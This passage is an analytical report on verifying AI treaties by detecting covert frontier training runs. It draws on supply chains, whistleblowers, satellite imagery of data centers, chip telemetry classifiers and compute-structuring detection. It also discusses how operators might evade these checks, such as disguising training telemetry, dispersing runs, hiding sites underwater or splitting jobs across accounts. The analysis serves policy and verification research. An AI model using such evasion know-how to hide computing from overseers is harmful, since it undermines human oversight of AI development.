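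A more ambitious system would also link company registers, leases, building permits, grid applications and job advertisements. It might connect a new company's chip order to a warehouse leased by another company with the same director, or detect several related companies each placing chip orders just under the reporting threshold. This could work well against a private operator using ordinary banks. But American banks already file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can pursue, and complicated ownership is normal for data centers. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will also have joint owners.

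The payment depends heavily on whether the operator buys or rents chips. Buying 10,000 chips would cost $300 million to $400 million at the $30,000 to $40,000 per chip that Epoch AI uses for CoreWeave's recent purchases. Renting 10,000 H100s for the 29 days needed to reach 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, based on about 7 million chip-hours at $2 an hour. Many legitimate cloud customers spend that much. A state could avoid most outside banks by paying a domestic supplier from a secret budget.

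An auditor could still ask whether the stated purpose makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a major AI company claiming to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. It also suggests collecting information from suppliers of other data center equipment.

Orders for large transformers can give early warning, since manufacturers often need more than a year to deliver them and buyers may order them long before the chips arrive. Factories and power companies buy them too. Large water-cooled chillers are somewhat more specific, since they make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A single buyer ordering transformers, chillers and fast networking equipment is almost certainly building a data center, though probably a legal one. The order may also include a delivery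 address, which helps locate the building.

Concealing a training run can involve additional suppliers, whom investigators could question. Baker and colleagues note that an operator hiding a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centers.

### Recruitment and silence

Training a frontier model has so far taken hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Job advertisements might therefore reveal a new covert project, as might a group of engineers leaving AI companies for an employer they will not name.

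Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development. An intelligence agency could plausibly follow a group of that size, but its members often change jobs. If there were 20,000 of them and a tenth moved each year, the 200 moves needed to staff a covert team would be hidden among 2,000 ordinary ones. A state could also borrow a complete team from an existing company without advertising any jobs.

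People may still be the best evidence of early research, which needs very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Scher expects AI systems to take over more of the research, as do Baker and colleagues, so future covert teams may be smaller and recruitment may provide weaker signs of them.

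When experts stop publishing, it is sometimes a sign of secret work. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the air force at Voronezh, he looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that there was a secret bomb programme and wrote to Stalin that April.

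The story is broadly true, but popular versions overstate the letter's influence. Soviet intelligence had obtained British reports on a uranium bomb by the autumn of 1941, and it is unclear how much Flyorov influenced the decision to resume Soviet work in 1942. American physicists had also begun withholding fission papers in 1940, largely to avoid helping Germany, before the bomb project he suspected existed. The army's Manhattan Project began only in the summer of 1942. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion in 1940 would have mistaken a precaution for a weapons programme.

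A halt in publishing would be much harder to interpret in AI. Leading companies already keep most of their training methods secret for commercial reasons, so there is less published work to go missing. An individual researcher may stop publishing after becoming a manager or joining one of those companies. Under a broad ban on frontier research, law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too, making the sign nearly useless. Scher instead proposes watching for papers that appear, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear literature. That could catch people who break the rules openly, perhaps for ideological reasons, but a careful covert team would publish nothing.

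### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

An insider can say what the chips are for, which the other signs don't show. The usual model for encouraging such reports is the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues cite a case against Merrill Lynch in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement. A covert state programme would probably pay no fine, so the monitor would have to fund the rewards itself. Scher also suggests anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

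Baker and colleagues propose letting staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has told the monitor, because money is of little use to an employee who does not know that anything is wrong. An engineer who knows that a cluster was used in March to train a model could then spot a false declaration that it was serving customers. Baker and colleagues also recommend regular in-person meetings, since an employer can block calls and messages.

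The chance of a report rises quickly with the number of people involved. Suppose each member of a team has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. For a team of 287, the size of GPT-4's, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. For a team of 30, it is only 26%. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the larger team's chance falls to about 25%. The real chances are not independent, because a security service would choose loyal people, watch them and tell most of them little. Even so, the calculation suggests that an operator gains a lot by keeping its team small.

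Interviews can expose a violation without a willing informant, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other on details. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but the presence of a government official could also frighten the researcher into silence. Scher would use polygraphs as an extra screen, but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability. If polygraphs are unreliable, testing thousands of researchers would produce many false suspicions.

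Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept communications without the suspected state's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But publishing this evidence may expose the source, and other governments may suspect the agency of shaping it to suit a policy. Scher also proposes sting operations, in which investigators pose as a covert project and see who offers to join or sell them chips. These can identify people willing to break the rules, but they do not show that a real project exists.

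Human sources, unlike technical sensors, can also invent what they report. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. American agencies circulated nearly a hundred reports based on his account, but these did not corroborate one another because they all came from him. The United States used his claims in its public case for the 2003 invasion. They were false, and he later admitted inventing them. He was seeking asylum in Germany when he began talking, so his case is a warning for a programme that offers asylum in exchange for information.

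An honest source could also cause a false alarm. A technician at a codebreaking site who sees guards, false company names and racks of new chips may report a forbidden training run. The SEC limits the incentive to exaggerate by paying whistleblowers only after a successful case, and an AI monitor could likewise withhold rewards until it has confirmed the report. It should also ask for details that someone else can check, such as chip serial numbers, a supplier's invoice or the building's address.

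## Construction, cooling and power as signs of a hidden data center

An informant's tip or a shipping record is more useful once the monitor has found the building. A large data center takes up land, uses a lot of electricity and releases almost all of it as heat. Satellites can detect some of this without the host's consent. But even a clear sign usually shows only that a building contains many computers.

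### From cleared ground to a recognisable data center

The first sign of construction is cleared ground. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers a square 10 metres across. Epoch AI uses them to date land clearing and new buildings, according to its *Methodology*. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used the same satellites to measure how green the ground was before and after work began. Nineteen sites showed a detectable break between 2020 and 2025, and fourteen showed a substantial loss of vegetation. Cleared ground is a poor indicator on its own, because warehouses and housing estates start the same way and a desert site has little vegetation to lose.

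The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, written by a trained imagery analyst, lists the stages of construction. Builders lay out the halls, pour foundations, put up a steel frame, and add a roof and cladding. They then install cooling and electrical equipment. The last stage is commissioning, when the operator tests the systems and starts them up. While the foundations are exposed, an analyst may be able to work out how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold. Once the roof hides them, a monitor who has just found the site has to rely on earlier images, if any exist.

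A data center becomes recognizable only towards the end of construction. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation, which steps down high-voltage electricity for the site. A warehouse of the same size would have trucks and loading bays along its edges.

A data center's substation, backup generators and cooling fans are not always visible. Substations in China are often housed in plain rectangular buildings, as they sometimes are in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Backup generators are becoming a less reliable guide to a site's size, because the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak demand. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects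 that design to become less practical as chips run hotter, but for now an analyst who ruled out every building without visible fans would miss some very large clusters.

Construction gives a fairly long warning. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI follows take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. For much of that time, the building's purpose is unclear to a monitor. Public permits can shorten this period, since an American air-quality permit may list every generator before it arrives, but a government hiding a site would be unlikely to publish one.

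### Checking what builders say at Ajman and Memphis

In October 2024 Khazna, an Emirati data center company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt (MW) facility in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with dated satellite images. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows a marked perimeter and disturbed soil, which is consistent with Khazna's account. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows large areas without foundations, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The schedule also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of an initial phase in December 2026.

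Khazna overstated its progress, perhaps for publicity, while a covert operator would want to understate it. The same comparison should work in both cases, because a monitor that knows a building's stage of construction can estimate the earliest date chips could start running there.

The oldest image from Ajman was taken in May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the data center. It shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units next to a large housing development. These look like any other building site, and an analyst can identify them as the start of a data center only because of the later announcement.

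xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis was already running, so the study used satellite images to identify its halls, substations, turbines and cooling units. It checked some findings against permits and statements from the local utility. The utility had published an annotated picture showing that one substation had a planned capacity of 150 MW. Another substation looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. The utility's plan to supply a further 150 MW supported this.

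Imagery also exposed a breach of the rules at Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Regulators had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. This is a good precedent for checking a declared limit, but the people who ordered the flight already knew where the site was and what to count.

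### Estimating power from fans

Nearly all the power a chip draws turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment must be roughly proportional to its computers. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explains that his team often has little direct information about power, so it uses cooling to estimate power, and power to estimate computing capacity and cost.

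Epoch AI's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products. They used these to relate a unit's cooling capacity to features visible from above, such as its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the space it takes up. Epoch AI then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

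IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power capacity of the whole facility divided by that of the computing equipment. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

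One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's standard factors. The cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the computers in the building could therefore draw about 175 to 210 MW.

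Capacity estimates based on photographs of cooling units are usually imprecise, because the same unit removes different amounts of heat at different fan speeds and operating temperatures, and a photograph shows neither. Epoch AI concludes from manufacturers' specifications that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. A site estimated at 200 MW might therefore have a capacity of 100 to 400 MW.

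The errors have been smaller in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, the estimates were almost exact. Elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, the model's errors were larger at first, and the researchers adjusted it using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate for an unfamiliar design. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is implausible for a building of that size.

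Estimating computing capacity from power adds another source of error, because chips differ in efficiency. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power and the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has less power, at 946 MW, but the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s. New Carlisle therefore has about 1.27 kW per H100-equivalent, and Colossus 2 has about 0.85 kW. At these rates, a 200 MW site could hold anywhere from about 158,000 to 235,000 H100-equivalents.

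Errors in power estimates matter much less for detecting an undeclared site than for checking the size of a declared one. If an agreement forbids undeclared clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, an undeclared site estimated at 200 MW is far over the limit even if its true power is half that. If a host declares 100 MW and the monitor estimates 150 MW, the difference is within the possible error, yet the extra 50 MW could power about 50,000 H100s.

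### Heat and steady demand

Ordinary photographs show that a site has cooling equipment, but rarely whether the equipment is running. Thermal images can help. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal imagery, released a picture of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, taken from space at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and says it reveals activity in the cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, which illustrates the main weakness of heat as a sign of AI training, since cryptocurrency mining also turns electricity into heat.

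Thermal images may be most useful for showing when a finished site starts operating, since ordinary images have stopped changing by then. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images for this. A monitor without access to the airspace could use thermal satellite images instead, but the Federation of American Scientists still considers their use on data centers a subject for future research.

Electricity records provide a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten say the pattern to look for is a high, continuous load that varies little between day and night. This rules out most offices and shops, but not smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants or cold-storage warehouses. Cryptocurrency mines can also draw as much power as a very large hidden cluster. American officials have identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, enough for about 75,000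 H100s, and the largest reach 500 MW.

National electricity statistics are useless for finding a single site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 2.5% of China's average power generation, so a 100 MW facility would use less than one part in ten thousand of it. The monitor needs records for individual customers, which a rival state is unlikely to share.

The load of a training run can be steady over hours but jump from second to second, because thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) tested whether swings in AI load show up in SCADA data, the measurements that operators use to control a power grid. The detector flagged 52.0% of the time windows that contained an episode of AI load and found only five of 13 clusters of episodes, with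 a false-alarm rate of 20.8%. An alarm was about 2.5 times as likely during an episode as at other times, which is weak evidence if the detector runs all day. Lawful and covert data centers can also both produce these episodes, so an alarm would not distinguish between them.

### Finding a building nobody has announced

Most published work on data center imagery begins with a tip. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases, then examines images of them. When the New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched Madison County for newly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

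This has worked well for sites whose owners are not hiding them. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (90% interval 30% to 79%), up from 15% in November 2025. Much of the remainder is probably in smaller or less publicised sites, since Epoch AI prioritises large ones and is still expanding its coverage outside the United States.

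Researchers disagree about how well a search would work without tips. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that imagery alone can find even data centers of 50 to 100 MW or more, because the buildings may look too generic. Cost is also an obstacle for private researchers, though less so for an intelligence agency with its own satellites. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering Texas once would cost at least $10 million, and sites under construction need to be photographed repeatedly.

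Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic. They say satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, based on an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built in 2025 to pick out data centers. By their account, it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are too few to establish much about small data centers. A classifier that finds half of all small data centers would still miss all four one time in 16. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW. The perfect score for larger sites is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were 20, a classifier that finds only 86% of large sites would have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

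More seriously, Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers. Its detection rate is almost meaningless without that figure, since a program that labelled every building a data center would also find all the large ones. In a search of a whole country, where nearly every picture shows no data center, a false-positive rate of even 1% could produce far more false alarms than discoveries. The rate also depends on the test pictures, since a data center is probably easy to tell from a field or a row of houses and much harder to tell from a cryptocurrency mine.

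Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this single analysis, and they recommend using satellites as a first filter and corroborating the results. That seems right, because the classifier gives some reason to think that large data centers look distinctive but does not show that a monitor could search a country for them without making an unmanageable number of mistakes.

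### How the signs fade with size

Smaller sites are harder to find mainly because they use ordinary cooling equipment. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and their ratings of satellite surveillance. The power figures assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | What else fits the description | Satellites, if the operator hides nothing | Satellites, if the operator hides the site |
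|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large groups of cooling towers or chillers | Large cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories | Work | Work partly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centers, plus mines and factories | Work | Fail |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Fail | Fail |
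| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers like those of ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings | Fail | Fail |

A site with 10,000 H100s stands out because the computers fit into roughly 2,000 square metres but need the kind of cooling that normally serves a much larger building. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. But the United States has more than five million commercial buildings, most of them small, so well over 100,000 of these smaller buildings have a cooling tower. An analyst would have to judge the size of the towers as well as their presence.

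An operator with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and mid-size offices. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and needs only the kind of packaged cooling found on 43% of American commercial buildings. More detailed images won't help distinguish these clusters from ordinary buildings if the cooling equipment is the same.

The data center counts in the table are also out of date. They come from a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, who gave only a 70% chance that the true number was between 335 and 1,325. They thought their estimate was probably too low because it missed many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. Epoch AI now lists 96 AI data centers with a combined IT capacity of 15.1 GW. Nearly all opened in 2024 or later or are still under construction, so the number of lawful sites above 10 MW is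 almost certainly higher than in 2023.

The usefulness of satellites therefore depends heavily on how strict the agreement is. They have a good chance of finding the 100,000 or more H100s that an operator would need to exceed 10^27 FLOP quickly. But 1,000 H100s can exceed 10^24 FLOP in a month, and they fit in a building that looks like a small hospital. More efficient chips will make detection harder by fitting the same computing capacity into smaller sites.

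Combining satellite images with electricity records does more to expose hidden data centers than to prevent false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two methods independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an odd amount of power. This holds when an operator disguises a building, since the disguise does not reduce its electricity use. But a cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment and a flat load, so both methods would probably flag it for the same reason.

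### Concealed, underwater and dispersed sites

Koopmanschap and Barten think a monitor cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively hides it. They consider the upper end of that range difficult to conceal, and admit that their treatment of concealment is uncertain. Hiding one sign may expose another. A site that generates its own electricity disappears from the utility's records, but its turbines may be visible from above, as they were at Memphis. For underground sites, Koopmanschap and Barten mention instruments that detect vibration from cooling machinery. These must be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a country.

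The seabed has attracted attention as a place to hide a data center because seawater would cool it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents, and finds no fundamental obstacle to cooling them or supplying the 150 to 200 MW required. But the scale would be new. Microsoft's best-known underwater module, which spent two years off Orkney in Scotland, drew 240 kilowatts, so 150 MW would take more than 600 of them.

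Maintenance is the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians on land can replace a faulty cable or connector quickly, but current underwater modules stay sealed until a ship lifts them. A rich state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the project would be much more expensive and slower. Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only for an operator that cared more about secrecy than efficiency.

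They also conclude that an underwater cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. Its warmth would seldom be measurable at the surface except in shallow, calm water. Sensitive microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the sound alone would be weak evidence. Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables needed, and relatively few shipyards can build large pressure vessels. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly.

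Teague and colleagues think a state would probably prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where repairs are simpler and construction attracts less notice. Their case against the seabed depends heavily on how much hands-on repair a training cluster needs. It will weaken if hardware becomes more reliable or robots learn to replace faulty parts inside a sealed module.

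An operator could also avoid building anything conspicuous by spreading a run over many small sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have the same computing power as one site with 10,000, though the distance between them would probably slow the run. Each small site would draw about 1 MW and have unremarkable cooling. The sites of about 5,000 chips that worry Scher and Thiergart would draw about 5 MW each. Clymer's sample had no data centers in that range, so his results don't show whether satellites would find them.

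Dispersal gives the monitor more chances to find a site. If it had an independent 10% chance of noticing each of ten sites, it would have a 65% chance of noticing at least one. But a 1 MW site looks like a small, lawful data center even after the monitor has found it. The monitor would have no reason for alarm until it discovered that the ten sites belong together, perhaps through a common owner or a shared supplier.

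Separate sites also have to exchange results during training. In an ordinary cluster this traffic stays inside the building, which is one reason Koopmanschap and Barten expect little from intercepting a data center's outside connections. A dispersed run would have to send some of it over links between sites, where an intelligence agency might notice the volume or the regular timing. Developers are working on training methods that need much less communication, mostly for legitimate reasons such as using data centers that are far apart. As those methods improve, dispersing a run will slow it down less and produce less traffic to notice.

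## Signs of training in monitored computers and finished models

A data center can look the same from outside whether its chips are training a model, running one for customers or forecasting the weather. To tell these apart, a monitor needs measurements from the computers, which requires the operator's consent, legal power over a cloud company or protected instruments in the hardware. Otherwise, the monitor has to wait until somebody releases or uses the model and look for evidence in the model.

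### How training differs from other computing

When a language model answers a user, a process called inference, chips pass text through the model's weights to produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training also passes text through the weights, but then calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first step. Training on a token therefore takes about three times as much computation as processing it during inference.

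Training also needs more memory than inference. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each weight, because the chips store corrections and running averages alongside the weight, while inference often needs only 2. At those rates, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 gigabytes (at least 14 H100s) to train and 140 gigabytes (at least two H100s) to run. But a busy inference server fills its spare memory with data from users' conversations, so full memory alone is a poor sign of training.

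| | Pre-training | Serving users | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | High and steady over hours, with rapid swings as chips pause together | Usually lower on average, and follows customer demand | Varies widely, sometimes as steady as training |
| Memory | Weights, corrections, running averages and intermediate results | Weights and data from current conversations | Depends on the problem |
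| Traffic between chips | Heavy and regular | Lighter, except when a large model is spread over many chips | Often heavy and regular in large simulations |
| Traffic with the outside | Very little | A constant stream of requests and replies | Usually little |
| Duration | About 100 days for a typical frontier model | As long as the service has customers | Hours to months |

Any one of these measurements can mislead on its own. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, examined how many operations an H100 performs for each byte it moves from memory. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried, 101 (35%) fell within the range for training. Processing a long prompt before starting an answer looked almost identical to training by this measure. A monitor therefore has to track how several measurements change over time.

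Reinforcement learning blurs the difference further, because the model may write thousands of tokens while attempting a task before training adjusts its weights. Writing these attempts is ordinary inference and takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, compared with 6 for training on that token. If the developer trains on everything the model writes, writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. Its share of the time can be much larger, because chips spend longer waiting for data when they write one token after another. If utilisation is 10% during writing and 40% during training, writing takes 57% of the chips' time, or 73% if the developer discards half of the attempts before training.

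Developers often give the two jobs to separate groups of chips. The group that generates the attempts is running inference, and its telemetry looks that way, so a monitor would have to notice that those chips keep receiving new weights. Another clue is text that never leaves the data center, since a chatbot sends much of its output to users. But a company whose engineers rely on AI agents will also generate a lot of text that no customer sees.

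### Classifying work from chip telemetry

In a study published in June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia's chips already make available, taken once a second. The readings include power draw, temperature, memory in use and traffic between the chip and the rest of its computer. None reveals the model's weights or training data, so a company could share the readings without giving away its main trade secrets.

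The researchers recorded 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 chip-hours, on nine types of Nvidia chip ranging from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. The researchers had disguised 421 of the training runs.

The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A program called a random forest then classified each window by combining the results of 400 decision trees. They tested the program on runs they had not used to build it.

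The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. A window of training was therefore about 32 times as likely to cause an alarm as a window of other work. This makes an alarm much stronger evidence of training than the power swings that grid operators can measure from outside.

A false-positive rate of 3.06% for half-minute windows could still mean a lot of alarms. A chip that never trains has 2,880 such windows in a day, and about 88 of them would be flagged. A monitor would presumably act only on persistent alarms. This helps less if the mistakes are concentrated in a few kinds of work, because a customer whose program resembles training would set off alarms all day.

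The 98.2% figure also comes from a fairly easy test, in which the classifier could have learned from other runs of the same program. When the researchers held out whole programs, the classifier averaged 97.6% on undisguised work. Its accuracy was higher, at least 99.4%, on undisguised runs from a chip model absent from its training data.

Disguised training was harder to detect. Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between inventing disguises and rebuilding the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. The final classifier caught every disguise it had trained on. For disguises it had not seen, it caught 95.2% on average when the designer had no access to the classifier, but only 43% to 87% for the hardest ones, whose designer could study an earlier version. The 43% was for a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, and missing that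 matters less than missing a full frontier run.

Rahman and Tajdari report no separate false-positive rates for these harder tests. This is a serious omission because a classifier can catch more disguised training by labelling more work as training.

Disguises that spread training over several chips were easier to catch, at 99.6% or more, because the chips have to exchange results. This is encouraging, since a frontier run needs thousands of chips. But the largest test used eight chips in one computer, and the traffic between separate computers may look different.

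The tests also covered a narrow range of lawful work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test servers handling many users at once, which is probably the main activity in many large AI data centers, so the false-positive rate in a real data center could be well above or below 3.06%. Their list of training runs contains no reinforcement learning, so the miss rate for modern post-training is unknown. They did not test Google's TPUs or Huawei's chips either.

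The results also depend on readings that haven't been falsified. A customer who rents chips usually cannot alter what the cloud company measures, but an operator who owns the hardware might be able to. The researchers assume that future chips will protect the readings and sign them before sending them to the monitor. Without that protection, the 98.2% figure is weak evidence of whether monitoring would catch a state hiding a run in its own data center.

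The researchers expect energy use to remain hard to disguise because training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a finished model. This helps only if the monitor knows roughly how many tokens the chips processed, since a server running a finished model can use as much energy by handling three times as much text. A separate power meter could still catch some evasion. On one desktop computer, the researchers compared the chip's own power readings with those from a meter at the wall plug. Several disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

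### Compute structuring

An operator that rents chips might also try to keep the size of a run out of the records through compute structuring, which means splitting the run across accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below a compute threshold. The term comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a large payment to avoid a report. The parts can run one after another, each continuing from the weights the last one produced, or run at the same time and exchange results.

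Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose to find divided training runs using records that cloud companies mostly keep already. These records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, how fast data moved between the machines, and how much data went in and out. The companies would also have to verify customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, because each company sees only its own part of a divided run.

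The first step sorts individual jobs using thresholds for three measures: the total operations the rented chips could perform, the operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training, and a job that exceeds none is dismissed. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job if the legal limit is 10^26, the figure in an American executive order that President Trump's administration rescinded in January 2025. An operator would then have to split a training run at the legal limit into more than a hundred jobs to keep each one below the threshold.

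The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that follow one another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. The method flags the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed is enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. The speed rule rests on Seferis and Fist's assumption that a developer who needs longer will have fallen too far behind to matter.

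This speed rule would probably flag many lawful customers. Reaching 10^26 operations in three years takes about 10^18 operations a second, the peak speed of roughly 1,060 H100s. Since exceeding the speed threshold is enough to trigger an inspection, a company that rented 1,100 H100s for a single day would be due for one, even though its job could amount to only a thousandth of the legal limit. At $2 per chip-hour, the day would cost about $53,000. An animation studio finishing a film, a drug company screening molecules or a startup with a popular chatbot could spend that much.

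Other customers could trigger the combining rules. A laboratory that trains hundreds of small, unrelated models would look like a laboratory training one large model in stages. A company that runs similar jobs with two cloud providers and copies data between them might appear to be running two halves of one job.

Seferis and Fist prefer too many inspections to a missed run, and they expect the extra inspections to be a modest burden because few companies can afford frontier training. Their argument works for customers spending $100 million, but the speed rule also covers much smaller ones. Raising the threshold to the speed needed to finish a run in one year would exempt anyone using fewer than about 3,200 H100s, but it would also let a patient operator stay under the threshold and finish sooner than the current rule allows. Telemetry could clear the animation studio and the drug company,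 but not the laboratory, because it is training models. Seferis and Fist base the proposal on reasoning about possible cases and do not test it on real cloud records to measure how many customers it would flag.

The method also depends on recognising that several accounts belong to one customer, and the shell companies that hide chip purchases could hide rentals too. It does not cover an operator that uses its own data center and reports nothing.

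Seferis and Fist themselves identify one technical weakness, training that needs very little communication between its parts. They cite experiments that cut this traffic about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion weights on four servers. They think the remaining traffic would be noticeable in a frontier run, partly because it would recur at regular intervals. This is plausible but not certain. Sending a trillion weights at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes. If a normal run did this every 10 seconds, a 500-fold reduction would leave one transfer every 83 minutes. That averages about 3 gigabits per second, which a large video service or a backup system could easily match.

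### An unexplained jump in capability

After training, the first sign of a covert run might be a model that is better than its developer's known chips should allow. A monitor can compare the computing power those chips could have supplied with the amount rivals needed to reach the same capability. If rivals needed much more, the developer may have had access to chips the monitor didn't know about.

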